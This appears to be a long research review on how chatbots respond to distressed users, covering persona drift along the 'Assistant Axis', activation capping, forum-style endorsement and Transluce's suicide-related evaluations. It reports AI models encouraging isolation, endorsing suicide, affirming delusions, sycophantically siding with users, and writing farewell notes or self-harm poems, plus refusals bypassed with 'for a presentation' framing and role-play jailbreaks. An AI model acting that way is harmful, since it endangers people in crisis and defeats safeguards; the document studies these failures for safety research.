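In a second experiment, Lu and colleagues steered two base models, Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, towards the assistant end of the axis as they completed openings such as "My job is to". Steering made the completions describe therapists, consultants and other helping professions more often, and a religious or spiritual purpose less often. The assistant role therefore seems to be based partly on human helpers in the pretraining text. Since therapists are among those helpers, comforting a distressed person doesn't in itself take a model out of its role.

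### Which conversations cause drift?

To study drift, Lu and colleagues had three other models (Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5) play the user in four kinds of conversation: coding, writing, therapy-like talk, and philosophical discussion of AI. For each kind, they wrote five characters by hand and generated 20 topics per character, which gave 100 conversations per kind, each up to 15 turns long. One therapy character was a perfectionist graduate student who writes about a thesis and a difficult relationship with an advisor late at night, when no therapist is available. The target models received no system prompt.

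In coding and writing conversations, the models moved a little but mostly stayed within the assistant's usual range. In therapy-like and philosophical conversations, they ended up much further towards the role-playing end. This happened with all three models and all three simulated users, though to different degrees. Gemma also drifted somewhat in writing conversations, probably because some users asked for particular creative voices. Llama drifted more in philosophical conversations than in therapy-like ones, so emotional talk is one of several triggers and not always the strongest.

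The simulated users' instructions may have contributed to the drift. They said the exercise was meant for "evoking interesting persona behavior" in the other model, which isn't a goal real users in distress would have. The simulated coding users had the same instructions, so this doesn't easily explain why the model drifted more in therapy conversations than in coding ones. But real emotional conversations could cause less drift than simulated ones.

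The researchers also grouped individual user messages by meaning and compared the model's replies. Requests for a checklist, a technical explanation or an edit kept the model close to its assistant role. It moved away from that role when users pressed it to reflect on its own nature, asked what its experience feels like, requested a specific authorial voice, or disclosed something painful. In one such disclosure, the user describes going to a pottery class with badly shaking hands.

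Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training ties a model only loosely to the assistant role. It is less certain why painful disclosures would draw the model out of that role. According to the document-inference account, a request for a checklist resembles the exchanges that post-training rewards, while a confession resembles many kinds of writing in which the person who answers is a friend, a lover or a fellow sufferer. Lu and colleagues' experiments don't test this explanation.

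Another possible explanation is that the axis partly measures tone. Traits at the assistant end include "grounded" and "transparent", and those at the other end include "dramatic" and "enigmatic". A gentle reply to someone who is grieving uses more emotional language than a reply about a spreadsheet, so it might score lower on the axis even if the model's character were the same. Researchers could check this by running replies written by experienced counsellors through a model and seeing where they fall on the axis.

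### Does the model move further with every message?

Anthropic, where several of the researchers work, says in its summary that the models drift "steadily" in therapy-like and philosophical conversations. That suggests the drift builds up slowly, with each sad message pushing the model one step further from where it was.

Another analysis by Lu and colleagues suggests instead that a reply's position on the axis depends largely on the user message just before it. They converted 15,000 user messages per model into numbers that represent meaning, and tested how well these predicted the next reply. The messages accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation (R²) in the reply's position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it had moved from the previous reply.

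Sad messages predict how close the model ends up to its assistant role better than they predict how far it moves from its previous position. This suggests that the effect depends mostly on the latest message, so a user who sends three despairing messages and then asks how to word an email to a landlord should get a fairly ordinary assistant's answer about the email.

One of the researchers' own conversations fits this picture reasonably well. Its opening message gave Qwen a criminal role, and the model started far from its assistant role. After enough practical questions, the model returned to its normal range and refused the next harmful request in half of the attempts. It didn't return immediately, so the earlier text still had some influence.

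A model can drift out of its assistant role even if each reply depends mainly on the user's latest message, because that message depends on the model's earlier replies. If a lonely user receives a reply full of devotion, their next message is likely to be more intimate, and it will draw a more intimate reply. Breaking this loop early should therefore matter more than the number of turns.

The R² figures don't rule out some accumulation across turns. The messages came from all four kinds of conversation, so part of the 53% to 77% may reflect that coding questions get assistant-like answers and philosophical ones don't. A message at turn 12 also contains traces of the previous 11 turns. Still, the results fit poorly with a document-inference account in which every bleak message counts in full, and better with one in which recent text has the most influence.

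Models may also differ in how quickly their style changes. *Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) found that emotional messages could switch a small Gemma model into a theatrical style immediately, while a small Llama model drifted into it over several turns. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) found that when models debated each other for 20 turns, their replies moved gradually towards an end state characteristic of each model. Each model in those debates was responding to a partner that was also changing.

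Coding does not always keep a model stable. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) copied a real coding session of thousands of steps at several points and asked each copy an unrelated question. They compared the answers with those that models gave after meaningless filler of the same length. Of 23 models, 17 scored at least 0.30 points lower after the coding session on a scale from 0 to 3 for sounding like the trained assistant. One model that normally disclaimed any preferences named Python as its favourite programming language.

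This drift often appeared by the first point measured and then persisted, which is further evidence against the idea that it builds up slowly. This finding doesn't directly contradict the earlier result, because Lu and colleagues measured activations while the model was answering coding questions, whereas many of the questions in *ContextEcho* asked the model about itself. Such questions were among the causes of drift in Lu and colleagues' conversations. When Ding and colleagues inserted a single exchange that reminded the model of its role, nearly all the models they tried this on returned to their usual manner, although their control tests suggest that other interruptions may work as well.

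### From drift to harm

Leaving the assistant role isn't harmful in itself. A chatbot that writes as a pirate for a child's birthday party has left it too.

Lu and colleagues tested whether distance from the assistant makes harmful replies more likely. They first had the models answer a harmless question in one of the 275 roles and recorded their position on the axis. They then sent one of 440 harmful requests, such as a question about carrying out a cyberattack. Models near the assistant end very rarely complied. Further away, compliance varied with the role. For example, the demon complied more often than the angel, though both are about equally far from the assistant.

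The correlation between position and the rate of harmful replies was 0.39 to 0.52, depending on the model, so position accounted for roughly 15% to 27% of the variation in that rate (the square of the correlation). These requests also came from someone seeking help with wrongdoing, so they provide little evidence of how a drifted model treats a person in distress. *The Assistant Axis* includes only a few individual conversations as evidence of that.

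In one conversation, a simulated user told Qwen about a traumatic experience that they were afraid to share with anyone else. Qwen presented itself as a uniquely understanding companion. As the user withdrew from other people, Qwen supported this and promised, "I will be with you forever". It also missed a possible allusion to suicide. Qwen's position on the axis fell slowly over the conversation.

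Another simulated user grew attached to Llama. At first the model was cautious and said its goal was to provide assistance, but it later claimed, "I've never interacted with anyone like you before". The user eventually wrote about wanting to leave the world behind. Llama did not recognise this as an emergency and endorsed the idea as an escape from pain.

In a third conversation, which involved possible delusions, the user came to believe they were awakening Qwen's consciousness. Qwen hedged at first, but by the time the user mentioned that their family was worried, it was telling the user they were not losing touch with reality and calling them a "pioneer".

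In all three conversations, the model gave its worst replies when it was far from its assistant role. But the researchers deliberately imitated behaviour that might lead to trouble, so the examples show that such failures can happen, not how often they do. *CoMPASS* (2026) studies one part of the problem on a larger scale by scoring how far chatbots accept a simulated user's attempts to form a one-sided emotional bond.

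### Activation capping

If drift contributes to these replies, preventing it should improve them. Lu and colleagues tried this with *activation capping*, which changes a model's activations only when they fall too far from the assistant:

h ← h − v·min(h·v − τ, 0)

Here h is the list of activations at one layer, v is the Assistant Axis scaled to length 1, h·v is the projection, and τ (tau) is the minimum projection the cap allows.

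In the earlier two-number example, with v = (1, 0) and τ = 2, a reply that has drifted to h = (0.5, 4) has a projection of 0.5. Since 0.5 − 2 = −1.5, and the smaller of −1.5 and 0 is −1.5, the formula adds 1.5 along the axis. The new activations are (2, 4), with a projection of exactly 2. A reply with a projection of 3 would not change, because 3 − 2 = 1 and the smaller of 1 and 0 is 0. In both cases the second number stays the same, because capping changes activations only along the axis.

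The researchers set the floor at the 25th percentile of projections from ordinary and role-playing replies, which was close to the assistant's average. Capping one layer didn't make a useful difference, so they capped 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80, in the middle to later part of each model.

The test used 1,100 combinations of a harmful question and an instruction to play a character likely to answer it. Without capping, these attacks succeeded 65% to 88% of the time across the three models. The paper reports that capping reduced the rate of harmful replies by nearly 60%, while Anthropic's summary gives roughly 50%. Even the larger reduction would leave about a quarter to a third of the attacks successful.

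Capping did not lower overall performance on four tests, which covered following instructions, general knowledge, school mathematics and emotional intelligence. Some settings raised scores slightly. But the researchers used these same tests to choose the best of many combinations of layers and floors, so results on new tests would probably be somewhat worse.

Lu and colleagues also sent the user messages from the conversations with distressed users to the capped models. Qwen still offered comfort but gently encouraged contact with other people. Llama recognised the suicidal message as a sign of serious distress. With the user who believed in an awakened AI, the capped Qwen hedged and suggested healthier behaviour. Because changing the activations changed the replies, this is better evidence that position on the axis matters than a correlation would be. However, Lu and colleagues replayed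 only a handful of conversations, and the user messages were fixed, so they could not respond to the improved replies. Lu and colleagues also don't claim that those replies were the best possible.

Side effects are hard to rule out with general tests of ability. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) examined a direction meant to make a small Llama model less sycophantic. Steering with it passed the usual test, because the model agreed less with what users said, but the model also agreed less with true statements. Capping could have a similar hidden side effect for distressed users, such as replies that are safer but more distant. The emotional intelligence test offers some reassurance, but it contains only 171 problems and can't show whether a grieving person would feel heard.

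### What takes the assistant's place?

A model's position on the axis doesn't identify which character it is playing. A model halfway to the role-playing end might be writing as a devoted partner, a prophet or a tired friend.

Steering experiments suggest how models might behave outside the assistant role. When Lu and colleagues steered models away from it, Qwen tended to claim to be human. Playing an economist, for example, it said it was born in São Paulo. Gemma preferred non-human identities, and Llama took on both kinds. With stronger steering, the models often wrote mystical, poetic prose whatever the question. An emotional conversation probably doesn't have exactly the same effect as steering, but an invented past or a dark, poetic style would be unhelpful to someone in crisis.

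Danilov and colleagues come closer to identifying one of these voices. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into many features, most of them inactive at any moment. In Gemma-3-4B, which is newer and much smaller than Gemma 2 27B, they found two features that are usually active when the model plays a role or tells a story and usually inactive when it answers as the assistant. They call the associated state Immersive Simulation Mode.

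The model sometimes entered this state without being asked to tell a story or play a role. One of the two features was active in up to 23% of samples in which the user expressed stress and 16% of those with anger, but the average was only 2.6% when the emotion concerned the user and 0.8% when it concerned someone else. Some replies included stage directions and theatrical wording, and suppressing the features made the model respond more as it usually does. These results, from a different method, partly support Lu and colleagues, though the model was small and the replies were only 50 tokens long.

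A model that has left the assistant role may also be easier to move again. *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (2026) reports that simulated users' messages changed a chatbot's internal behaviour scores more when it was instructed to role-play than when it was instructed to be an assistant. Persona vectors each measure a named trait, so a reading for sycophancy alongside the model's position on the axis could distinguish a model that was becoming more agreeable from one that was becoming more theatrical.

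### Other languages and newer models

Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, rebuilt the English axis for Qwen 3 32B with only 30 roles and 50 questions. Their version had a cosine similarity of 0.964 with the original, so the measurement is repeatable in that model. They then built an axis for each of 30 other languages. Similarity to the English axis ranged from 0.911 for Spanish down to 0.378 for Swahili, and was generally lower for languages with fewer web pages. Two separately built Swahili axes had a similarity of 0.886, so random variation is unlikely to explain the gap, although nobody had checked the machine translations of the prompts.

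This would cause problems for capping because the model's ordinary replies in all 30 languages fell below the floor calibrated for English, so the English cap would alter them even when nothing was wrong. Ordinary replies in languages with less text on the web also started closer to the role-playing end, and Yoo and colleagues suggest that a smaller push would be enough to take the model out of its role in those languages. If so, a distressed person who writes in Swahili may have less protection than one who writes in English, but the researchers tested harmful requests, not conversations with distressed users.

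The three models Lu and colleagues studied were modest in size even when the research came out in January 2026, and none of them wrote out private reasoning before answering. Transluce found that newer models almost never endorse suicide, which suggests that the Llama conversation is a poor guide to how often current chatbots fail in that way. This finding doesn't show whether newer models drift less or have learned to stay safe in whatever character they drift into. Outside researchers can't find out for ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, because measuring a model's position on the axis requires its activations, which only the companies can access.

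## What happens when a chatbot answers like a member of a support forum?

Saha and colleagues found that chatbots rarely sound like members of a support forum. But a chatbot can keep its polite manner and still follow a forum's habits by immediately accepting the writer's account, agreeing about who is to blame and suggesting that the writer leave. Forums for abuse survivors have good reasons for these habits, but some of those reasons don't apply in a private conversation with a program that has only one side of the story.

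### How survivor forums answer

People who post about sexual violence on Reddit get much the same kinds of reply whatever their posts contain. *Stigma and Support in Online Sexual Violence Narratives on Reddit* (Bandela, Bindal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 3,675 posts and 5,131 direct replies from three forums. The researchers checked a language model against human labels, then used it to sort the replies by the kind of support they offered. Information and advice were the most common, followed by what the researchers call esteem support, such as telling posters that they are brave or did nothing wrong. Posters who described shame, blame or a fear of being judged received slightly more esteem support, and those who described none of these received slightly more information.

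In affirming replies, the chatbot tells users it believes them before asking any questions. One such reply, as the researchers paraphrase it, includes "We hear you. We believe you." A program that rates how confident a text sounds scored every kind of reply high and the affirming ones highest.

This confidence suits the people who post there. Shame, guilt and self-blame appeared in 1,809 posts, more than any other form of stigma. One poster had kept pushing a man away but felt guilty for not telling him to stop. A reply that weighed both sides would probably have deepened that guilt.

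Forums also give people words for what has happened to them. Some have a label for the abuser in their name, such as r/raisedbynarcissists, one of twelve forums from which *Digital Voices of Survival* (2025) gathered accounts of domestic violence. Hui, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating website resources shared online amongst women with intimate partner violence experiences*, examined 170 links that members of r/domesticviolence had posted in reply to 78 requests for help. About 28% led to explanations of abuse, such as its stages or the motives of abusers. The most popular was a book, Lundy Bancroft's *Why Does He Do That?*

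Such explanations can help because many survivors don't recognise what they are going through as abuse. But Hui and colleagues warn that members may also use popular psychology articles to "diagnose" someone's partner with narcissistic personality disorder. They didn't count how often this happens.

Members often encourage abuse victims to leave. *Punched in the Balls*, a study of Reddit replies to men abused by their partners, describes commenters praising posters for moving out or going to the authorities. Leaving may be right for someone in danger, but how they leave matters. Hui and colleagues cite research showing that the risk of being killed is highest around the time a victim leaves, and they worry about "just leave" advice that ignores this. Only 20 of the 170 links they examined covered warning signs of lethal violence or how to escape safely. They counted only links, so they would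 have missed safety advice that members wrote themselves.

### What changes when a chatbot does the same?

Forum members can draw on experience. Earlier research that Hui and colleagues cite found that 71% of requests for help on such forums drew replies about members' own experiences. A woman who left a violent partner can describe what she would do differently, and the reader can judge how similar their situations are. Some forums also include professionals. In the community that *Women in Need* studied, 13% of posts offered professional advice, mainly from moderators, social workers and safe house staff.

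A person's choice of forum is also evidence about their situation. People who post on r/domesticviolence have usually begun to suspect that they are being abused, so members who believe them will mostly be right. A general chatbot may get a similar message from someone with a violent partner, someone in an ordinary quarrel, or an abusive person who sincerely feels wronged. If it believes all of them, it will be wrong more often than the forum's members are.

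Forum members can also disagree with one another, which should be an advantage, but they don't always do so. Pirate Wires, an online magazine, describes a thread in which a 23-year-old man who was tiring of his girlfriend's anxiety and depression asked whether he was the problem. Every commenter advised him to break up with her. Bryant Zadegan, a moderator of r/relationship_advice, told MEL Magazine that anonymous strangers "just want to feel right with the advice they give". Some people get hurt on forums too. *Losing One's Story* (2023) is about vulnerable people who were harmed while seeking support on Reddit, many after exhausting other sources of help.

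A forum thread usually goes quiet after a while, but a chatbot answers every message within seconds for as long as the user keeps writing. The psychiatrist Boardman writes in *The Relationship Advice Making us Lonelier* that a forum post leaves out much of a couple's history, including their tender moments and the writer's own part in the trouble. A long conversation may fill in some of that history and give the chatbot a detailed picture of the partner, but all of it comes from the user.

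### Has forum advice become harsher?

The best-known figures on advice to leave come from George Shao, a computer science student at the University of Waterloo. According to Pirate Wires, he used AI to select and categorise the most upvoted comments on r/relationship_advice posts since 2010. Levkoff, in *Love, Unpacked with Logan*, puts the number of comments at 1.1 million. People usually quote Shao's chart as showing that "end the relationship" rose from about 30% of the advice in 2010 to nearly 50% in 2025. Advice to set boundaries or try therapy also became more common, while advice to communicate or compromise declined.

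With so many comments, chance is unlikely to explain the trend, but the chart has other limits. It covers only the most-liked comments, which may be blunter than average. The press accounts also don't report how often the AI miscategorized comments.

Another problem is that the posts may have changed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that commenters recommend leaving in 80% of posts about cruelty and 20% of posts about ordinary friction. If posts about cruelty grew from one in six to half of all posts, the overall share of advice to leave would rise from 30% to 50% without any commenter becoming quicker to recommend it. Some users of the forum complain that people now post AI-generated stories with obvious villains to attract attention, which would also raise that share. AI may have written some of the comments as well. Pirate Wires suspects this of one top comment, with about 14,000 upvotes,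 which told a wife that she was "finally seeing clearly".

In an essay for Mere Orthodoxy, a Christian magazine, Samuel James assumes that a chatbot trained on Reddit would give the same advice as Reddit's users, in the same proportions. He cites a report that Reddit is the second most common source for chatbots' answers, after YouTube. That doesn't show that a model has learned to give Reddit's advice, because a chatbot can look up a thread without having been trained on it. Post-training can also change how a model uses the threads it has learned from. The models Saha and colleagues tested tended to recommend therapy or a support group, even though they were answering real Reddit posts. A fair test would give a current chatbot a sample of posts from r/relationship_advice and compare how often it and the commenters recommend leaving the relationship.

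### Measuring endorsement in chatbot replies

Chi and colleagues measured how far a chatbot agrees with the user's version of events, though they didn't measure advice to leave. Their experiment compared GPT-5.6's ordinary replies with those it gave as a friend or a therapist. It used 2,991 posts, about half from venting forums and half from advice forums. The researchers excluded posts that used words such as "venting" or "advice", so the model had to infer what the person wanted from other cues in the post.

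Two other language models, Qwen3.8-Max and Claude Sonnet 5, judged whether each of the nine behaviours was present and, if so, rated its strength from 1 to 4. The researchers grouped the behaviours into soothing, reframing and endorsement, with three in each group.

The endorsement score is the average of three ratings, for treating an uncertain interpretation as fact, agreeing with the user's moral judgement, and heightening the emotion. "They clearly don't respect you" scores 3 on the first because it presents someone's private attitude as known. "That was unfair and disrespectful" scores 2 on the second. A reply that contained both but didn't heighten the emotion would score (3 + 2 + 0) / 3, or about 1.7.

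If a user says that an assault was their own fault and the chatbot replies that they did nothing wrong, the reply is scored as reframing because it contradicts the user's judgement. Agreeing with the self-blame would be scored as endorsement. So some of the most valuable things that members of survivor forums tell people would not be scored as endorsement.

The table shows how the friend and therapist instructions changed the scores compared with replies that had no persona instruction. The changes are in standard deviations, a measure of how much scores typically vary.

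| Behaviour | Friend | Therapist |
|---|---|---|
| Soothing | +0.35 | +0.48 |
| Reframing | −0.08 | +0.22 |
| Endorsement | +0.21 | −0.10 |

Both instructions made the replies more soothing, but they moved reframing and endorsement in opposite directions. The effects were fairly small, though each instruction was only two sentences long. When Chi and colleagues adjusted for reply length, the gap in endorsement between friend and therapist grew from 0.31 to 0.43. The directions were the same with an earlier model, GPT-5.3, and differently worded instructions.

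The friend endorsed users mostly by agreeing with them. The share of replies that presented uncertain interpretations as fact was 13 percentage points higher for the friend than for the therapist, and the share that agreed with users' moral judgements was 7 points higher. The two didn't reliably differ in how often they heightened the emotion, so a check for angry or dramatic language would miss most of the difference between them.

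Venting posts also drew more endorsement than requests for advice, by 0.31 standard deviations, or 0.23 after adjusting for factors such as topic and the amount of conflict described. The gap in endorsement between the friend and therapist roles was wider for venting posts too. A companion app with a model prompted to act as a friend could therefore produce the most endorsement when a user is venting.

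This would fit the idea that a venting post leads the model to answer as people on venting forums do. A simpler explanation is that someone who asks "What should I do?" gives the model a question to answer, while someone who writes that their sister ruined everything leaves it little to do except comfort them, agree or disagree. The posts in the two groups also came largely from different people, so the type of post may not have caused the difference.

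### Would users notice?

Chi and colleagues showed 90 of the replies to 94 American adults. Each participant read one post and its three replies, without being told that an AI had written the replies. They rated each reply's helpfulness from 0 to 4 and looked for the nine behaviours.

Two clinically trained raters had examined 60 of these replies and agreed on 30 instances of endorsing behaviour. The majority of the ordinary raters found 18 of the 30 (60%), as well as 86% of the soothing behaviour and 67% of the reframing. They seldom reported endorsement where both trained raters had found none.

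With only 30 instances, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 75%. The trained raters often disagreed about endorsement, with an agreement score of 0.40, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.80 for soothing. They agreed on these 30 instances, so these were probably among the clearer examples. If so, ordinary readers would do worse on subtler ones.

Participants rated the friend and the therapist about equally helpful, with averages of 2.87 and 2.78. A developer who relied on such ratings in post-training would get almost no signal that the friend was endorsing more. A model could therefore become too agreeable without learning the habit from forums.

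These participants judged replies to other people. Someone who is upset might find endorsement even harder to spot, or might notice it because they know what they left out of their account. For *Chat, Should I Leave Him?*, Tseng and Liang (2026) recruited 25 people who use AI for relationship advice and interviewed 17 of them. Chi and colleagues cite this work as evidence that users notice excessive agreement and try to manage it. People who recognise the problem can ask for the other side of the story, but someone in acute distress may not think to.

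### What does agreement do to people?

Chi and colleagues measured only first replies, not how users felt or what they did afterwards. The best-known experiments on people's reactions are in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, which Myra Cheng and colleagues released in 2025. They found that 11 language models affirmed users' actions 50% more often than people did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. They then ran two experiments with 1,604 participants in total. In one, people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot.

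Participants who received the more agreeable replies became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated those replies as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. The experiments measured what people intended to do, so they don't show whether the conflicts lasted longer. They also didn't focus on people in crisis or with abusive partners, for whom being less willing to make peace might be good.

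In *ELEPHANT*, also from 2025, Cheng and colleagues gave models the same moral conflict from each person's point of view. In 48% of cases, the models sided with whichever person was writing. If both partners in a couple consulted a chatbot after an argument, each could therefore get a reply that took their side. Newer models may behave differently.

Repeated agreement could also keep a person focused on what went wrong. In 2002 the psychologist Amanda Rose described *co-rumination*, in which friends repeatedly discuss the same problems, speculate about them and dwell on the bad feelings. In her study, schoolchildren who did this more had closer friendships but also more symptoms of depression and anxiety. The study can't show which caused which, since unhappy children have more problems to discuss. Chi and colleagues use co-rumination as an analogy for what a chatbot might do. Unlike a friend,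 who will eventually change the subject or need to sleep, a chatbot will discuss the same text message night after night if the user asks.

### When the user is right

A chatbot trained to doubt one-sided accounts could fail people whose accounts are true. Some of the men in *Experiences and Impacts of Intimate Partner Violence Against Men in Northern Ireland* had relatives who at first didn't believe them. In *Domestic abuse among female doctors*, a British doctor remembers explaining everything to her GP. The GP, who like a chatbot had heard only her side, told her that it was domestic abuse and wasn't normal. She described this as "a massive relief", because until then she hadn't understood what was going on.

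Some survivors say chatbots have helped them in a similar way. *The Intersection of ChatGPT and Reddit* (Ahuja, DeSena and Spiegel, 2024) discusses a post on r/NarcissisticAbuse by a user who had asked ChatGPT to analyse an ex-partner's messages for emotionally abusive tactics. The user found the answers enormously validating, and other members commented that they kept ongoing chats for the same purpose. The letter suggests that counsellors might recommend ChatGPT as immediate, short-term support.

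This evidence is thin because it comes largely from one popular thread, and people who had a bad experience may not have joined in. The poster had also already judged the sender, asking for help with an email from "my narcissistic ex". But the actual messages gave ChatGPT more information than a summary of a quarrel would have. It could point to a threat in an email without claiming to know the sender's personality.

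Reflexive even-handedness is also risky. One of Chi and colleagues' examples of reframing suggests that "sometimes people react defensively when they're stressed". That is a reasonable thought about a partner who snapped over dinner, but it excuses a partner who shoved the user, who may have already heard the same excuse from that partner.

The judges had instructions to describe what each reply did, whether or not it suited the situation, so the therapist replies' lower endorsement scores don't prove that those replies were better.

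### Can a model recognise abuse?

A chatbot could adjust its reply if it could tell when someone was describing abuse. *CRADLE BENCH* (Byun, Lipschutz and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on 600 Reddit posts that mental health professionals had labelled for seven kinds of crisis, including domestic violence, rape and child abuse. Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-5 gave exactly the right set of labels for about 82% of posts, and a small Llama model did so for 50%. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave no answer for 14 posts because a content filter blocked them. In a real conversation, such a filter could leave someone who had just disclosed abuse with no reply.

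The scores may be slightly too high for GPT-5 and Claude. A psychologist rechecked 131 posts where the original labels differed from GPT and Claude models' answers, so any correction was more likely to favour those models than the others. Newer models, though, would probably do better on the same posts.

Real conversations are often less clear than the test posts. Many of the posts came from forums such as r/domesticviolence, and the professionals labelled a post only when it contained clear signs. The British doctors who had been abused often only hinted at it when they sought help, and some of the professionals they saw asked further questions.

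Even a perfect classifier would detect only what an account describes, so an abusive man who wrote convincingly that his wife was violent would get the same label as a real victim.

### Replying without knowing which case it is

Suppose a user writes, "He went through my phone again and now he won't speak to me. I'm so done." A forum-style reply might call him a controlling narcissist and tell the user to get out. A reflexively balanced reply might ask whether something made him feel insecure.

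If the user is afraid of him, the forum-style reply could hurry them into leaving without a safety plan, and the balanced reply could make them feel responsible for his behaviour. If this is an ordinary quarrel, the forum-style reply presents a serious accusation as fact. The balanced reply might be useful in that case, but it would come too soon for someone who first wants to feel heard.

A better reply would acknowledge that it is upsetting to have your phone searched and then be ignored, and could say that going through someone's phone without permission is wrong. That is mild agreement with the user's moral judgement by Chi and colleagues' criteria. But the reply would not judge the man's motives or character, and would ask whether he has done other things like this and whether the user is ever afraid of him.

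A chatbot can find out much more by asking about fear than by guessing. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20 of every 100 people who send this message have an abusive partner. When asked whether they are afraid, 16 of those 20 would say yes, as would 8 of the other 80. Then 16 of the 24 people who say yes have an abusive partner, compared with 4 of the 76 who say no. Because some people with abusive partners say no, that answer shouldn't settle the matter if the user later mentions something worrying.

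If the user says yes, the chatbot can speak more firmly about the danger and suggest a domestic violence service that can help with safety planning. Hui and colleagues point out that people who stay with an abusive partner also need ways to reduce the risk, so the chatbot should offer this whether or not the user decides to leave. Because this partner searches the user's phone, the chatbot should also warn early that he might read the conversation.

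## What happens when a distressed user asks for fiction or role-play?

Asking users whether they are afraid works because they are talking about their own lives. A user who asks for a story hasn't openly disclosed anything. If they want a scene of a woman writing her last letter, the despair is the character's, and a chatbot that asks how the user feels may seem to misunderstand fiction.

### One request from two people

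Suppose a novelist and a woman who lost her shop in March send a chatbot the same message. Each asks for an honest, unsentimental page in the voice of Ruth, a baker who has lost her shop and decided to die.

To write this well for the novelist, the chatbot should make Ruth's decision feel inevitable from her point of view. It should leave out the sister who would have taken her in, because Ruth has stopped thinking about her. The same passage would harm the second user more the better it was written, because it would give her a persuasive case for her own death, in something like her own voice and with no mention of her sister.

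Most of the failures so far involved a register the user hadn't asked for. Here the user asks for it, so a model that infers "dark fiction" from the conversation is right. The formula for inferring a setting treats settings as mutually exclusive, with shares that add up to 100%, but the second user is both writing a story and in danger. A model could be certain that it is writing fiction and still be wrong about the effect of its reply.

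Role-play adds another difficulty because the user and the chatbot both speak as characters. Suppose the user's character tells her flatmate, played by the chatbot, that she won't be around by spring. A flatmate who misses the hint and complains about the washing-up is believable and makes the scene sadder. But if the user was speaking for herself, she has hinted at suicide and the chatbot has failed to respond to it.

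### How Transluce tested the models

The largest test of such requests is part of Transluce's evaluation, published on 31 August 2026. Its 157 simulated users had suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania, and many were deliberately difficult cases. They talked to 77 model variants released between May 2024 and July 2026 by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, SpaceXAI, Thinking Machines, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. There were more than 50,000 conversations, or about four between each simulated user and each variant if they were spread evenly. Using the same simulated users with every model makes the comparison fairer than one based on real chats, where each model has different users.

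LLM judges scored the conversations for 14 behaviours. Transluce defined and validated these behaviours with more than 30 clinical experts from organisations including the American Psychological Association, Harvard Medical School and Crisis Text Line. Seven of the behaviours have a well-understood effect on people in crisis, and the other seven are exploratory ones that the researchers identified during the work.

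Creative writing that may be about the user's own suicide has been called a "gray area". Clinicians have good grounds to worry about a model that endorses suicide, but they know much less about how a bleak story affects the person who asked for it. A high rate of such stories in the results therefore shows that models write them, but doesn't show how much harm they cause.

Transluce checked the simulated users and the judges using human labelling, automated diagnostics and the anonymised data from OpenAI and Anthropic. According to *Study*, by the news site Axios, the two companies shared patterns from their users' chats, but not the chats themselves. The simulated users are therefore probably closer to people who use ChatGPT and Claude than to people who use other chatbots. Other researchers can check the scoring because the transcripts, the judges' results and the written criteria are public.

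The conversations were fairly short, averaging about 20 messages each, 10 from the user and 10 from the chatbot, for a total of just over a million. A user can get a poem in far fewer messages, but a role-play may have barely started after 20.

### What recent models still write

Obvious failures have become much rarer. Recent models almost never endorsed suicide and were much more likely than older ones to help users connect with other people for support. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of the simulated conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5.

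These percentages don't apply to ordinary use, because so many of the simulated users were hard cases. Transluce could reach the older models only through the API, the interface that developers use to build on a model, because the companies no longer offer them in their chatbot apps. The apps may have had safeguards that the API lacked, so the figures for these models may not match what app users saw.

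Axios reports that most models were too willing to help with creative writing about suicide, even for users whose distress they should have noticed. Sarah Schwettmann, Transluce's chief scientist, said that models "aren't great at detecting that" and help with the writing anyway. Transluce lists each model's rates in an interactive online report, but its announcement gives no figure for creative writing or role-play. Axios's description doesn't make clear whether the models did this occasionally or nearly every time.

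The two accounts differ on farewell notes. Axios groups them with creative writing as something most models were too willing to help with, while Transluce describes only a "few remaining instances" of practical help in preparing for death, such as notes to loved ones. Transluce ran the tests, so its description is probably more reliable. This matters because a farewell note is often less ambiguous than a story. A note addressed to the user's own children isn't fiction, though a novelist may need a farewell note for a character.

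Chatbots now often express concern and supply harmful material in the same reply. As Axios describes it, a model may tell the user to seek support and then supply the story or note anyway. This is an improvement on older systems, which were more likely to supply it without expressing concern. But the second user still gets the page about Ruth, even if a kind paragraph and a helpline number come before it. That reply would get full marks on a test that checked only whether the chatbot had offered support.

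One possible explanation is that post-training rewards a model both for noticing distress and for completing tasks. A reply that acknowledges the distress and then completes the task would earn both rewards, even though the distress is a reason to reconsider the task. Neither account includes a test of this explanation.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind gave Transluce special access to compare their chatbot apps with their APIs. The apps were not generally safer, apart from banners showing crisis resources, which appear alongside the story without changing its text. This suggests that tests through the API, which most outside researchers rely on, are a reasonable guide to how current apps reply.

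### Letters and a poem from 2025

A year earlier, researchers posing as teenagers easily got this kind of writing from ChatGPT. The AP article *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide* (August 2025) describes how one of them asked for a follow-up to a post about self-harm, "more raw and graphic" than the last. ChatGPT agreed at once and introduced the resulting poem as "emotionally exposed", saying that it respected "the community's coded language".

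The poem combines the register of an online community with that of dark verse. The researcher had asked for a post and so named the setting, so the poem doesn't show that a distressed user's tone can lead a model to write this way. It also doesn't show where ChatGPT learned the coded language, which may have come from its training text or from earlier in the conversation.

ChatGPT also wrote farewell letters to parents, siblings and friends. It often gave helpful information, such as a crisis hotline, so the mixture of help and harm is not entirely new. When it refused a harmful request, the researchers could easily get around the refusal by saying the answer was "for a presentation" or for a friend, according to the version of the story published by PBS, and calling the request a short story takes no more effort.

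### Long role-play in real conversations

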